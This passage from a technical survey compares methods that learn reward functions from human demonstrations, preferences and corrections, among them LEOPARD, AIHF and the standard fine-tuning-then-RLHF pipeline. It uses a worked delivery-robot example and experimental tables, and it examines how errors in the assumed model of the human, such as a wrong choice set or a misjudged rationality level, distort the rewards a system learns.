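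The two alternatives were AILP and the common practice of learning a reward from demonstrations first, here with deep maximum-entropy IRL, and then refining it with preferences. Each method got two or four positive demonstrations and between 64 and 512 preferences. The table shows each method's average final score under the true reward, using the best of several training settings for each alternative.

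| Environment | LEOPARD | IRL, then preferences | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD outperformed the alternatives in every test by a wide margin, partly because it used the ranking of the demonstrations, which the alternatives can't use. It also kept learning from demonstrations throughout, whereas the two-stage method can lose what it learned from them while learning from preferences. AILP's low scores should be read more cautiously because the experiments used only its loss functions, leaving out its initial exploration phase and its method of choosing questions, although LEOPARD had no such extras either.

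The Cliff Walking results also exclude runs in which the agent fell off the cliff so often that it distorted the average. This removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the 16 runs for the two-stage method's best setting, so it probably didn't favour LEOPARD.

A second experiment varied the type of feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant. For example, runs that combined preferences and demonstrations used half as many of each as runs with only one type.

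| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and positive demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Positive demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and Ant. The mixture of preferences and positive demonstrations did best only in Half Cheetah, and came second in Cliff Walking and Ant. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. In Ant, for example, the two scores differ by 370, while the standard errors are 390 for demonstrations alone and 322 for the mixture. The mixture was never far behind the best, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which kind of feedback will suit a task.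 Negative demonstrations helped in Cliff Walking, where avoiding one mistake matters most, but mostly hurt elsewhere.

With demonstrations alone, LEOPARD beat deep IRL in three environments. In Cliff Walking, deep IRL scored higher (849 against 580), but the difference is within the noise.

### When the agent overtakes its demonstrator

LEOPARD ranks a positive demonstration above everything the agent does, however good the agent becomes. This ranking is usually right early in training. Once the agent has learned to copy the demonstration, the ranking is wrong but mostly harmless. Suppose the robot has taken the demonstrated route B ten times, and A and C once each. The demonstration's probability is 0.07 if $w=0$, 0.09 if $w=1$ and 0.07 if $w=3$. No reward can rank B above itself, so the demonstration now carries almost no information.

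Overtaking can lead the robot to learn the wrong reward. Suppose an owner with $w=1$ demonstrates route A, and the robot has tried B and C. Ranking A above both has a probability of 0.04 if $w=0$, 0.21 if $w=1$ and 0.73 if $w=3$. The robot therefore settles on $w=3$ and gives up B, the better route it had already found. If the owner then says that B is better than A, $w=3$ still fits best, but a second independent answer favoring B changes the best fit to $w=1$. Preferences can therefore correct the false ranking, whereas demonstrations alone provide no data that contradicts it.

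The Half Cheetah results suggest that this doesn't always happen. The demonstrators' scores appear to have stayed below about 3,000, while LEOPARD's agent reached 5,650 with preferences and 5,020 without them. The most likely explanation is that the pool still contained the agent's poor early trajectories, so most comparisons ranked faster running above slower running and the network extended the trend, as in T-REX. The last round's trajectories also never enter the ordering, because the reward network isn't trained again after that round.

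In the Atari game Breakout, by contrast, automatic labels lowered the score. This may be because a better Breakout player tunnels through the wall, which the demonstrator never did, whereas a better Half Cheetah does more of what its demonstrator did. Ranking the demonstrator first seems safest when improving means doing more of what was demonstrated.

The opposite assumption, that the agent always beats a negative demonstration, can also fail. Jason Brown and colleagues dropped it in Cliff Walking because an untrained agent there can easily be as bad as the negative demonstrations.

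DemPref's Iterated Correction avoids both assumptions by asking the person to rank the demonstration against new trajectories. This takes the person's time, but a person notices when the robot outperforms the demonstrator.

### Failed treatments and human corrections

In hospitals a learning program can't try out treatments on patients, so there is no agent behaviour to rank demonstrations against. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) ranks successful treatments above failed ones instead. To learn how to prevent septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, the method pairs records of patients who avoided shock with records of patients who went into it. It then adjusts a reward function until the Bradley–Terry model gives the successful record in each pair a high probability of being preferred. Within each record, decisions get more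 weight if they seem to have contributed to the outcome and if they were typical of that patient's group.

Islam tested the method on three hospital datasets of 3,726 to 8,188 records each by predicting clinicians' decisions in records held back from training. On the Mayo Clinic data, the overlap between predicted and actual decisions was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Without the failed records, it fell to 0.54. But removing either of two other components lowered it to about 0.55, and an older method with none of the three scored 0.74. So the comparisons with failures can't be the only cause of the improvement.

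Outcomes are also a questionable substitute for preferences. A very ill patient may go into shock despite excellent care, and a healthier one may recover despite poor care. Islam compares patients with similar starting risk when measuring how successful and failed treatment differ, but the pairs that train the reward mix high-risk and low-risk patients, so the reward may partly reflect how ill patients were initially. For one patient, the method recommended treatment seven hours before the clinicians gave any. We can't tell from the records whether earlier treatment would have helped, and a method can agree with clinicians without improving outcomes.

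People who correct a robot also provide comparisons, and they make a weaker claim than a demonstration does. A correction has to be better only than what the robot was about to do. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who had watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could interrupt it. They turned each correction into two kinds of comparison:

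- The corrected path is better than the rest of the path the robot had planned, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points.
- Each moment before the interruption is better than the next, because people presumably step in when things have been getting worse.

The first kind was good at inferring where the person wanted the arm to go, especially when it compared the paths point by point. The second predicted when the person would interrupt with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the point-by-point comparisons. A model with both kinds did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data, but it was not significantly better on either test than the best single kind. It also kept two separate value functions instead of merging the evidence into one.

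One weakness is that the comparison treats the person as rejecting a path they hadn't seen. They interrupted the robot before it finished its plan, so they had to guess what it would do next. Wang and Fitzgerald also haven't yet trained a robot on the learned values, so nobody knows whether it would need fewer corrections.

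## Joint learning in language models

Language models also learn from demonstrations and preferences, on a much larger scale than robots do. The standard training method uses demonstrations first and then preferences, so the demonstrations never directly train the reward function.

### The usual pipeline

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. For Meta's Llama 3, the collection contained more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The usual remedy, which Zeng and colleagues trace to work that OpenAI published in 2022, has three stages:

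1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce expert answers. This is behavioural cloning, and it produces a policy $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.
2. A reward model learns from pairwise preferences, using the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$.

Models that stop after fine-tuning generally do worse than models that complete all three stages. Demonstrations also usually cost more to collect than preferences. Some developers change these stages. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model only on rewards from automatic checks of its answers, but the model tended to mix languages. For R1, DeepSeek combined such checks with demonstrations and preferences.

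For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the third stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the penalty weight. The best policy has a simple form. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ over the policy's own answers, so both terms fit into one average:

$$-\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\kappa)}\right].$$

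Dividing the denominator by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, turns it into a probability distribution. Call that distribution $\pi^*$. The objective is then $\kappa \log Z(x) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\kappa)}{Z(x)}.$$

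The demonstrations determine the first factor and the preferences determine the second.

### What the reward model never learns

Suppose the delivery robot keeps a separate score for each route, since a neural network isn't restricted to a formula with one weight. In ten drives, its owner took A twice, B six times and C twice. Fine-tuning copies these proportions. The owner also compared A with C ten times and preferred A eight times, so the reward model scores A higher than C by $\log 4$, or 1.39. None of the comparisons included B, so they don't determine its reward.

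The table shows the final policy with $\kappa = 1$ for two possible rewards for B. The last column is the best fit to the drives and answers together, counting each drive and each answer once.

| Route | Owner's drives | Pipeline, B's reward midway between A's and C's | Pipeline, B's reward 2 lower | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 36% | 69% | 29% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 14% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 9% | 17% | 11% |

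The owner's favourite route can almost disappear because of a number that was not determined by any data. The drives contain plenty of evidence about B, but the pipeline uses it only in the first factor, where a bad reward can outweigh it.

Reward models for language have the same gap. They learn from pairs of answers, so if those pairs include no expert answers, nothing in the training indicates that expert answers are good. Demonstrations can still affect the reward model indirectly, because developers often build it from the language model fine-tuned on them. The reward model then starts with information about what expert answers look like, but it hasn't been trained to score them highly.

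Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, describe the pipeline's policy as maximising the sum of two rewards, one implicit in the fine-tuned model and one learned from preferences. Each reward comes only from its own data, so if there are few preferences, errors in the second reward enter the sum uncorrected.

Adding the two also counts the same information twice when they agree. An owner with $w = 1$ takes B on 58% of trips. If fine-tuning and the reward model both learn this owner's reward perfectly, the pipeline's robot takes B on 79%. This is an improvement here because B is the best route, but the extra confidence would be just as great if both sources shared a mistake.

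### Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback

Li and colleagues' alternative is Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Zeng and colleagues present again in their tutorial. It fits one reward $r_\theta$ to both datasets. For demonstrations $D$ and preferences $P$, it solves

$$\max_\theta\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in P}\left[\log \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r_\theta(x,y^-) - r_\theta(x,y^+)\right)}\right],$$

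where $\pi_\theta$ must be the best policy for that reward:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The upper problem selects a reward, and the lower problem finds the policy that reward leads to. The preference term is the usual Bradley–Terry likelihood, with $y^+$ as the preferred answer. The demonstration term measures how likely the expert's answer is under the policy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the demonstrations count, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, often the fine-tuned model.

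If $\lambda = 0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy, so one can fit it once to the preferences and then train a policy on it. These two steps are the second and third stages of the pipeline. Zeng and colleagues also weight the preference term, and setting that weight to 0 gives a method that learns a reward from demonstrations alone.

The demonstration term looks expensive because it requires the best policy for every candidate reward. But the formula for that policy gives

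$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\kappa} - \log Z_\theta(x),$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\nabla r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla r_\theta(x,y')\right]\right).$$

As in maximum-entropy IRL, each update raises the reward of the expert's answer and lowers the reward of the answers the policy would give. A few samples from the policy are enough to estimate the second part of the update.

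In practice, even finding the best policy for one reward takes too long, so AIHF alternates between short steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the current reward.
2. Pick expert answers from the demonstrations and have the current policy answer too.
3. Pick some preference pairs.
4. Update the reward so that expert answers gain on the policy's answers and preferred answers gain on rejected ones.
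5. Return to step 1.

Under some technical assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that this loop approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit and the policy is optimal for that reward. With a suitable step size, their bound on the remaining error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof doesn't guarantee that the loop finds the best reward overall.

In the delivery example, the joint fit balances the two kinds of evidence. Under this fit, the robot takes A on 29% of trips, more often than the owner's 20%, so the drives push A's reward down. The fit also predicts that the owner will prefer A to C in 7.1 of ten comparisons. The owner actually preferred A in eight, so the answers push A's reward up by the same amount. No comparison involves B, so the drives alone set its share at 60%.

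Li and colleagues write the joint policy as a weighted average of the policies that each dataset would give separately, and argue that averaging makes it less noisy than adding two rewards would. Their formula is only approximate with more than two options, because one factor in the weights depends on the policy and so changes when the datasets are merged. The main argument, that a large dataset can compensate for a small one, still holds. However, averaging also means that when the two sources agree perfectly, the robot reproduces the owner's habits, including mistakes. It would take B 58% of the time until someone lowers $\kappa$ and trains it further.

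In their version of step 4, Zeng and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference in reward between the expert's answer and the policy's, because the raw difference could grow without limit. Like LEOPARD, their method therefore treats every demonstration as preferred to the policy's answer, which they consider reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality.

### What the reference model does to the reward

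The joint fit in the table assumes a reference policy that takes every route equally often. B's reward is 0.74 higher than A's, in line with the owner's habits. If the reference is instead the fine-tuned policy, which already takes B 60% of the time, the joint fit gives the same final policy, but A's reward is now 0.36 higher than B's.

This reward is a correction to the fine-tuned policy. That policy already accounts for the owner's fondness for B, so the reward only has to shift some trips from C to A. The reward works when used together with the fine-tuned policy, but a new robot that maximised the reward alone would always take A, even though the owner drove B three times as often.

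The preference term has no such adjustment, so a reward that fits comparisons has to account for the whole difference between two answers, while a reward that fits demonstrations only has to account for what the reference model gets wrong. Li and colleagues derive both terms from one choice model, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula follows from it only if the reference model gives all answers equal probability, and a fine-tuned language model is very far from doing that. Fitting one reward to both kinds of data therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward itself represents what people want.

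### Small language models

Li and colleagues compared AIHF with the pipeline most directly in an experiment on Pythia, a family of small open language models. They took their data from a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers by a much larger model, with labels for which answer was more helpful or less harmful. They used 10,000 preferred answers as demonstrations and other pairs as preferences. The policies had 160 million, 1 billion or 2.8 billion parameters, and the reward model had 1.4 billion.

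AIHF eventually outscored the pipeline at all three sizes. The next table gives the scores that another reward model, Beaver-7B, assigned to the 1-billion-parameter policy. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural scale.

| Method | 5,000 preferences | 10,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SPIN | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Self-Play AIHF | 0.64 | 0.67 |
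| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

SPIN uses only demonstrations and trains the model with a DPO-like loss to favour them over its own answers. Direct AIHF adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, and Self-Play AIHF adds SPIN's loss to DPO. Neither of these AIHF variants builds an explicit reward. With 10,000 preferences, both did worse than the standard pipeline despite learning from demonstrations and preferences in a single stage, so the explicit reward seems to matter as well as combining the two kinds of data.

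Doubling the number of preferences helped the pipeline much more than it helped AIHF, which suggests that AIHF got most of its information from the demonstrations. AIHF's lead was larger than the variation between the three trials. But the demonstrations were the winning answers from comparisons, so a developer with this dataset would have the losing answers too. Training the pipeline's reward model on those 10,000 complete pairs would be a harder test of AIHF's advantage. The judge was also a learned reward model, so a policy could score well by exploiting weaknesses that the judge shares with the reward model used to train the policy.

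In another experiment, a model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the true reward was known because it was the score from an existing sentiment classifier. To make the training data, Li and colleagues trained a language model on that reward, saved it at intervals, and sorted the saved versions' reviews by score. They used the best reviews as demonstrations and the rest as preference data. With 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 preferences, AIHF's reward model gave its own policy's reviews a spread of scores close to the classifier's, while the pipeline's reward model matched poorly. With 3,000 demonstrations, AIHF also scored higher than the alternatives at almost any distance from the reference model, though it could score lower early in training. This is better evidence that demonstrations improve the reward model on the text the final policy produces, although the task is much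 simpler than general conversation.

### A 7-billion-parameter model

The larger experiment started from a Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by a language model. Li and colleagues used 208,000 UltraChat examples as demonstrations and 61,100 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. Both the demonstrations and the preference labels came from AI, so the experiment doesn't directly test how well the method learns from people.

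They scored each model by its average accuracy on six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.5% |
| SPIN | 60.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 61.7% |
| IPO | 62.1% |
| DPO | 63.2% |
| Direct AIHF | 64.3% |
| Self-Play AIHF | 64.5% |
| AIHF | 64.8% |

AIHF has the highest average score but does not lead on every benchmark. More than half of its lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 40.6%, behind IPO at 42.9% and Self-Play AIHF at 44.2%.

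The table also lacks the most relevant baseline, the standard pipeline with a separate reward model. Li and colleagues use Zephyr as their example of that pipeline, but its developers trained it with DPO, without a separate reward model. AIHF also departed from its description because the planned reinforcement learning algorithm could not run on eight 40-gigabyte graphics processors. Instead, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding demonstrations to the reward model's training.

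The weight on the demonstrations, $\lambda$, is another reason for doubt. Both terms are averages over their datasets, so counting each observation once would require a $\lambda$ of about 3.4. Li and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in Direct AIHF and got 63.5%, 63.8% and 64.3%. The best result came from the smallest weight, which is about 34,000 times smaller than 3.4. DPO, which is the same method with a weight of 0, scored 63.2%. It's hard to see how such a small demonstration term could add a whole percentage point, so other details of the training may be responsible for some of the gap.

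Li and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. According to Zeng and colleagues, AIHF's reward model for this test was trained on UltraChat answers paired with the base model's own answers, along with the UltraFeedback pairs. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for a reward model trained only on preferences. The demonstrations helped mainly on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on chat and 1.2 points on difficult chat, and rose by 0.3 points on safety.

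### Simulated robots

Li and colleagues also tested AIHF outside text, on three robots in the MuJoCo simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They trained an expert on the true reward and saved its policy at intervals. The best versions supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and weaker ones supplied 20,000 preferences. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrations had an average return of 11,635, compared with 9,434 for the preferred behaviour and 7,226 for the rejected behaviour.

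Averaged over three runs, AIHF did better than both the standard pipeline and Inverse Preference Learning. It started from a random policy, while the other two started from a policy cloned from the expert. Cloning gave the pipeline a good start, but reinforcement learning did not then improve on the cloned policy.

Much of this result is due to the data. The pipeline's reward model was trained only on mediocre behaviour, so it had to extrapolate to score anything better, while AIHF's was also trained on expert behaviour. This is close to the best possible case for joint learning. It would be useful to test joint learning with good preferences and poor demonstrations, since weak demonstrations sometimes hurt the agent's performance in Atari.

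### Rewards from demonstrations alone

If demonstrations can teach a reward model, a developer could try training without preferences. The 2024 paper *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* argues that even the supervised fine-tuning stage benefits from learning a reward. A 2025 paper, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, proposes the alternating algorithm that Zeng and colleagues describe, which is AIHF without the preference term. The language model answers the prompts in the demonstration set, the reward model learns to score the expert's answers above the language model's, and the language model then trains on the new reward.

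Zeng and colleagues tested this approach on UltraChat, starting from the same fine-tuned Mistral model. They evaluated the results on MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups out of 10.

| Model | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
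| Learned reward, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Learned reward, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, the learned reward's main advantage over SPIN was on follow-up questions. SPIN's score collapsed in the second round, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. The learned reward also did better on RewardBench than the scores implicit in the fine-tuned model or the SPIN model.

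### Does the reward add anything to fine-tuning?

The starting model had already trained on UltraChat, so a gain of 1.2 points from the same demonstrations is surprising. In principle, a reward can't add anything if the policy and the reward are flexible enough. Take any policy $\pi$ that fine-tuning might produce and define the reward

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

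Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives back $\pi$. Requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward therefore excludes no policies, and both methods have the same ideal solution, giving each answer its probability among the demonstrations. If the reference model already matches the demonstrations perfectly, the two halves of the reward gradient cancel and the reward does not change.

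Real models don't reach that ideal, and the two methods can fall short in different ways. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token from the expert's preceding text. When the model writes by itself, an early mistake can lead it into text unlike any the expert wrote, where further mistakes are more likely. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in which the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. A method that trains on the model's own answers can penalise these mistakes and teach the model to recover.

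Zeng and colleagues also cite a less pessimistic result from 2024. Foster, Block and Misra showed that if fine-tuning minimises its loss exactly, its guarantees don't get worse as the text gets longer, and their experiments supported this. Exact minimisation isn't possible with neural networks, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much the remaining error matters. Language is also a forgiving setting for cloning, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect, whereas the effect of a robot's action may vary.

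Fine-tuning and reward-based methods can also differ when the model is too limited to represent all the expert's answers. Fine-tuning heavily penalises giving a low probability to anything the expert wrote, so the model spreads its probability widely and may include poor answers. Some reward-based methods reverse the direction of the KL divergence, which penalises answers the expert wouldn't give and lets the model leave out some that the expert would. That can improve the typical answer but reduce variety. However, Wulfmeier and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version of inverse reinforcement learning performed well and kept answers diverse, and it didn't need the model to generate new text during training.

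Models trained with a learned reward score higher on MT-Bench than the starting model, but the comparison doesn't include a model that was fine-tuned further on UltraChat with the same amount of computing, so some of the gain could come from extra training. The evidence also comes largely from one research group. Siliang Zeng and Mingyi Hong co-wrote the AIHF paper, the tutorial and both papers that propose learning rewards from fine-tuning data.

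## When the model of the human is wrong

Any method that combines demonstrations and preferences needs a model of how people produce them. The model specifies which options the person had, how reliably they pick the better one and what kind of mistakes they make. In many of the experiments so far, a program supplied the feedback, and its mistakes followed the same model the learner used. Real people behave differently, and if the model is wrong, the learned reward can favor outcomes they chose by mistake.

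### Options the person never considered

After the owner drove along B once, the delivery robot inferred that $w=1$ was most likely, on the assumption that the owner had considered all three routes. If the owner didn't know that route C existed, the drive shows only that they chose B over A.

| | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier posterior, if the owner knew A, B and C | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
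| Probability of driving B, knowing only A and B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Posterior | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

With the correct choice set, the best guess moves from $w=1$ to $w=0$, because not taking C is no longer a sign that the owner minds the fragile objects. Both beliefs lead the robot to take B, so the error has no effect unless B is blocked. The robot with the wrong choice set then takes A, while the robot with the correct one takes C, because at its mean $w$ of 0.82, C scores −3.45 and A scores −4.

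*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more. To find out which such errors matter most, the researchers simulated people demonstrating paths through four grid worlds with lava. Each simulated person picked the best path from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with one given the right set, averaged over 24 cases per row.

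| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options, plus others | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference to behaviour. A negative loss means the error helped on average. For the delivery robot, wrongly including C helps if the owner's true $w$ is 1, raising the probability of the truth from 0.39 to 0.52. If the true $w$ is 0, C is the best route, and the same error lowers the probability of the truth from 0.47 to 0.24.

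In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose an owner with $w=3$ knows only about B and C and takes B, the better of the two, while the robot assumes the options were A and B. This owner would prefer A to B. The robot therefore gives the three values of $w$ probabilities of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14, making the true value the least likely. With the right choice set, the probabilities would have been 0.13, 0.37 and 0.50.

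Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large choice set, because the worst errors occur only when the robot leaves out something the person considered. But they mostly drew the sets at random, so their averages don't show how often real people cause each kind of error. In a single test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The best of these went through lava, and the robot's loss was 0.67.

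Comparisons are safer in this respect because both options are on the screen. They can also correct a misread demonstration. Suppose the owner has $w=0$ and drove B only because they didn't know about C. If the robot shows them A and C and they choose C, its belief becomes 0.46, 0.54 and 0.001, which still slightly favours $w=1$. If they also prefer C to B, the probability of $w=0$ rises to 0.70. A robot with the right choice set would have reached 0.70 after the first answer, so the error here adds about one question.

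### Trusting one source too much

Demonstrating is usually harder than comparing, so the rationality coefficient $\beta$ should often be lower for demonstrations than for comparisons. Yet many researchers use one value for both or leave $\beta$ out. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied how much this worsens reward learning.

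The researchers estimated $\beta$ by calibration. A person gives feedback as if a known reward function were their own, and the researchers find the $\beta$ that makes this feedback most probable. In simulated grid worlds, they used five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the simulated person chose very randomly, fitting $\beta$ worked much better than assuming $\beta=1$, and about as well as knowing the true value.

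Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the delivery robot's owner has $w=3$ and drove B by mistake. If the robot assumes $\beta_D=1$, the drive makes $w=1$ about twice as likely as $w=3$, and one answer preferring A to B puts $w=3$ ahead. If it assumes $\beta_D=5$, that ratio rises to 147, and the owner has to give the same answer five times to put $w=3$ ahead. If it assumes $\beta_D=0.2$, the posterior after the drive is 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, so the robot learns almost nothing from the drive but isn't badly misled by it.

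Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that a low $\beta$ is safe with a person who never makes mistakes, but their proof leaves out the sum over the other options. They claim that with such a person, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. The delivery robot is a counterexample. At $\beta_D=0.2$, a drive along B fits $w=3$ slightly better than $w=1$, even though an owner who never makes mistakes would drive B only if $w=1$. The simulations are better evidence for the advice, and so is the fact that a low $\beta$ keeps the belief close to the prior.

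The right $\beta$ also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best demonstration gives more information than the best comparison only when the person is fairly reliable. Someone who chooses almost at random will often demonstrate something uninformative, while a well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options. Demonstrations can therefore be a poor starting point with an unreliable person, even one who is just as unreliable at comparing.

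In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made the controls slippery so that demonstrating would be hard. For each reward, they fitted $\beta$ to the data from the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

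The experiments with MAVRL suggest that trusting a source too much can be worse than leaving it out. Baur and colleagues generated demonstrations with a $\beta$ of 0.1 but set it to 10 in the model. Rewards learned from these demonstrations alone scored 15 out of about 100 on the grid with a cliff and 10 on the grid with sparse rewards. Adding three sound types of feedback raised the scores only to 38 and 50, less than sound comparisons scored alone, so the robot might have done better by ignoring the demonstrations. The scores are averages of ten runs that varied a lot, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

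Metz and colleagues found demonstrations less fragile. In their experiments, noise weakened the match between the learned reward and the true one less for demonstrations than for ratings and comparisons, although the match for demonstrations was poor to begin with. Their result may differ from MAVRL's because the two methods use demonstrations differently. Metz and colleagues rank a demonstration above random behaviour, which is still correct if the demonstration is mediocre, whereas MAVRL treats every demonstrated action as nearly optimal.

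### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A low $\beta$ describes someone whose mistakes are random, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases: caring too little about later rewards, caring mostly about the most intense moment, and expecting good outcomes to be more likely than they are. They fitted $\beta$ as before, although no value of $\beta$ describes these people correctly. Fitting still helped with the first two biases, because it lowered the robot's confidence in its inferences. It didn't help with the third, and the fitted model often did much worse than one with the exact bias built in.

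Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a robot can't learn both a person's reward and their biases from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

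Suppose the delivery robot's owner always takes route C. Here are three explanations:

- The owner has $w=0$ and always chooses the best route.
- The owner has $w=3$ and always chooses the worst route.
- The owner takes C out of habit, and $w$ could be anything.

All three predict the observed drives perfectly. Watching the owner in other buildings would rule out some explanations, but not all. In every building, someone who always does what is best under $R$ behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst under $-R$. The Boltzmann model has the same problem, because reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the reward changes no probabilities. A robot that fits both $\beta$ and the reward has to assume from the start that $\beta$ is positive. This ambiguity is in addition to the one between rewards that even correct data can't separate.

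Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't reliably identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. It needs little more than that if the planner ignores the reward, or if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic account of the person's values and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite values either.

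They acknowledge that the argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They conclude that the robot needs assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake (normative assumptions), which it can't get from observation. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

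Adding preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. We can treat the owner's drives and answers as one larger policy, and the same proof applies. An owner with $w=3$ who always does and says the opposite of what they want would drive C and say that C is best.

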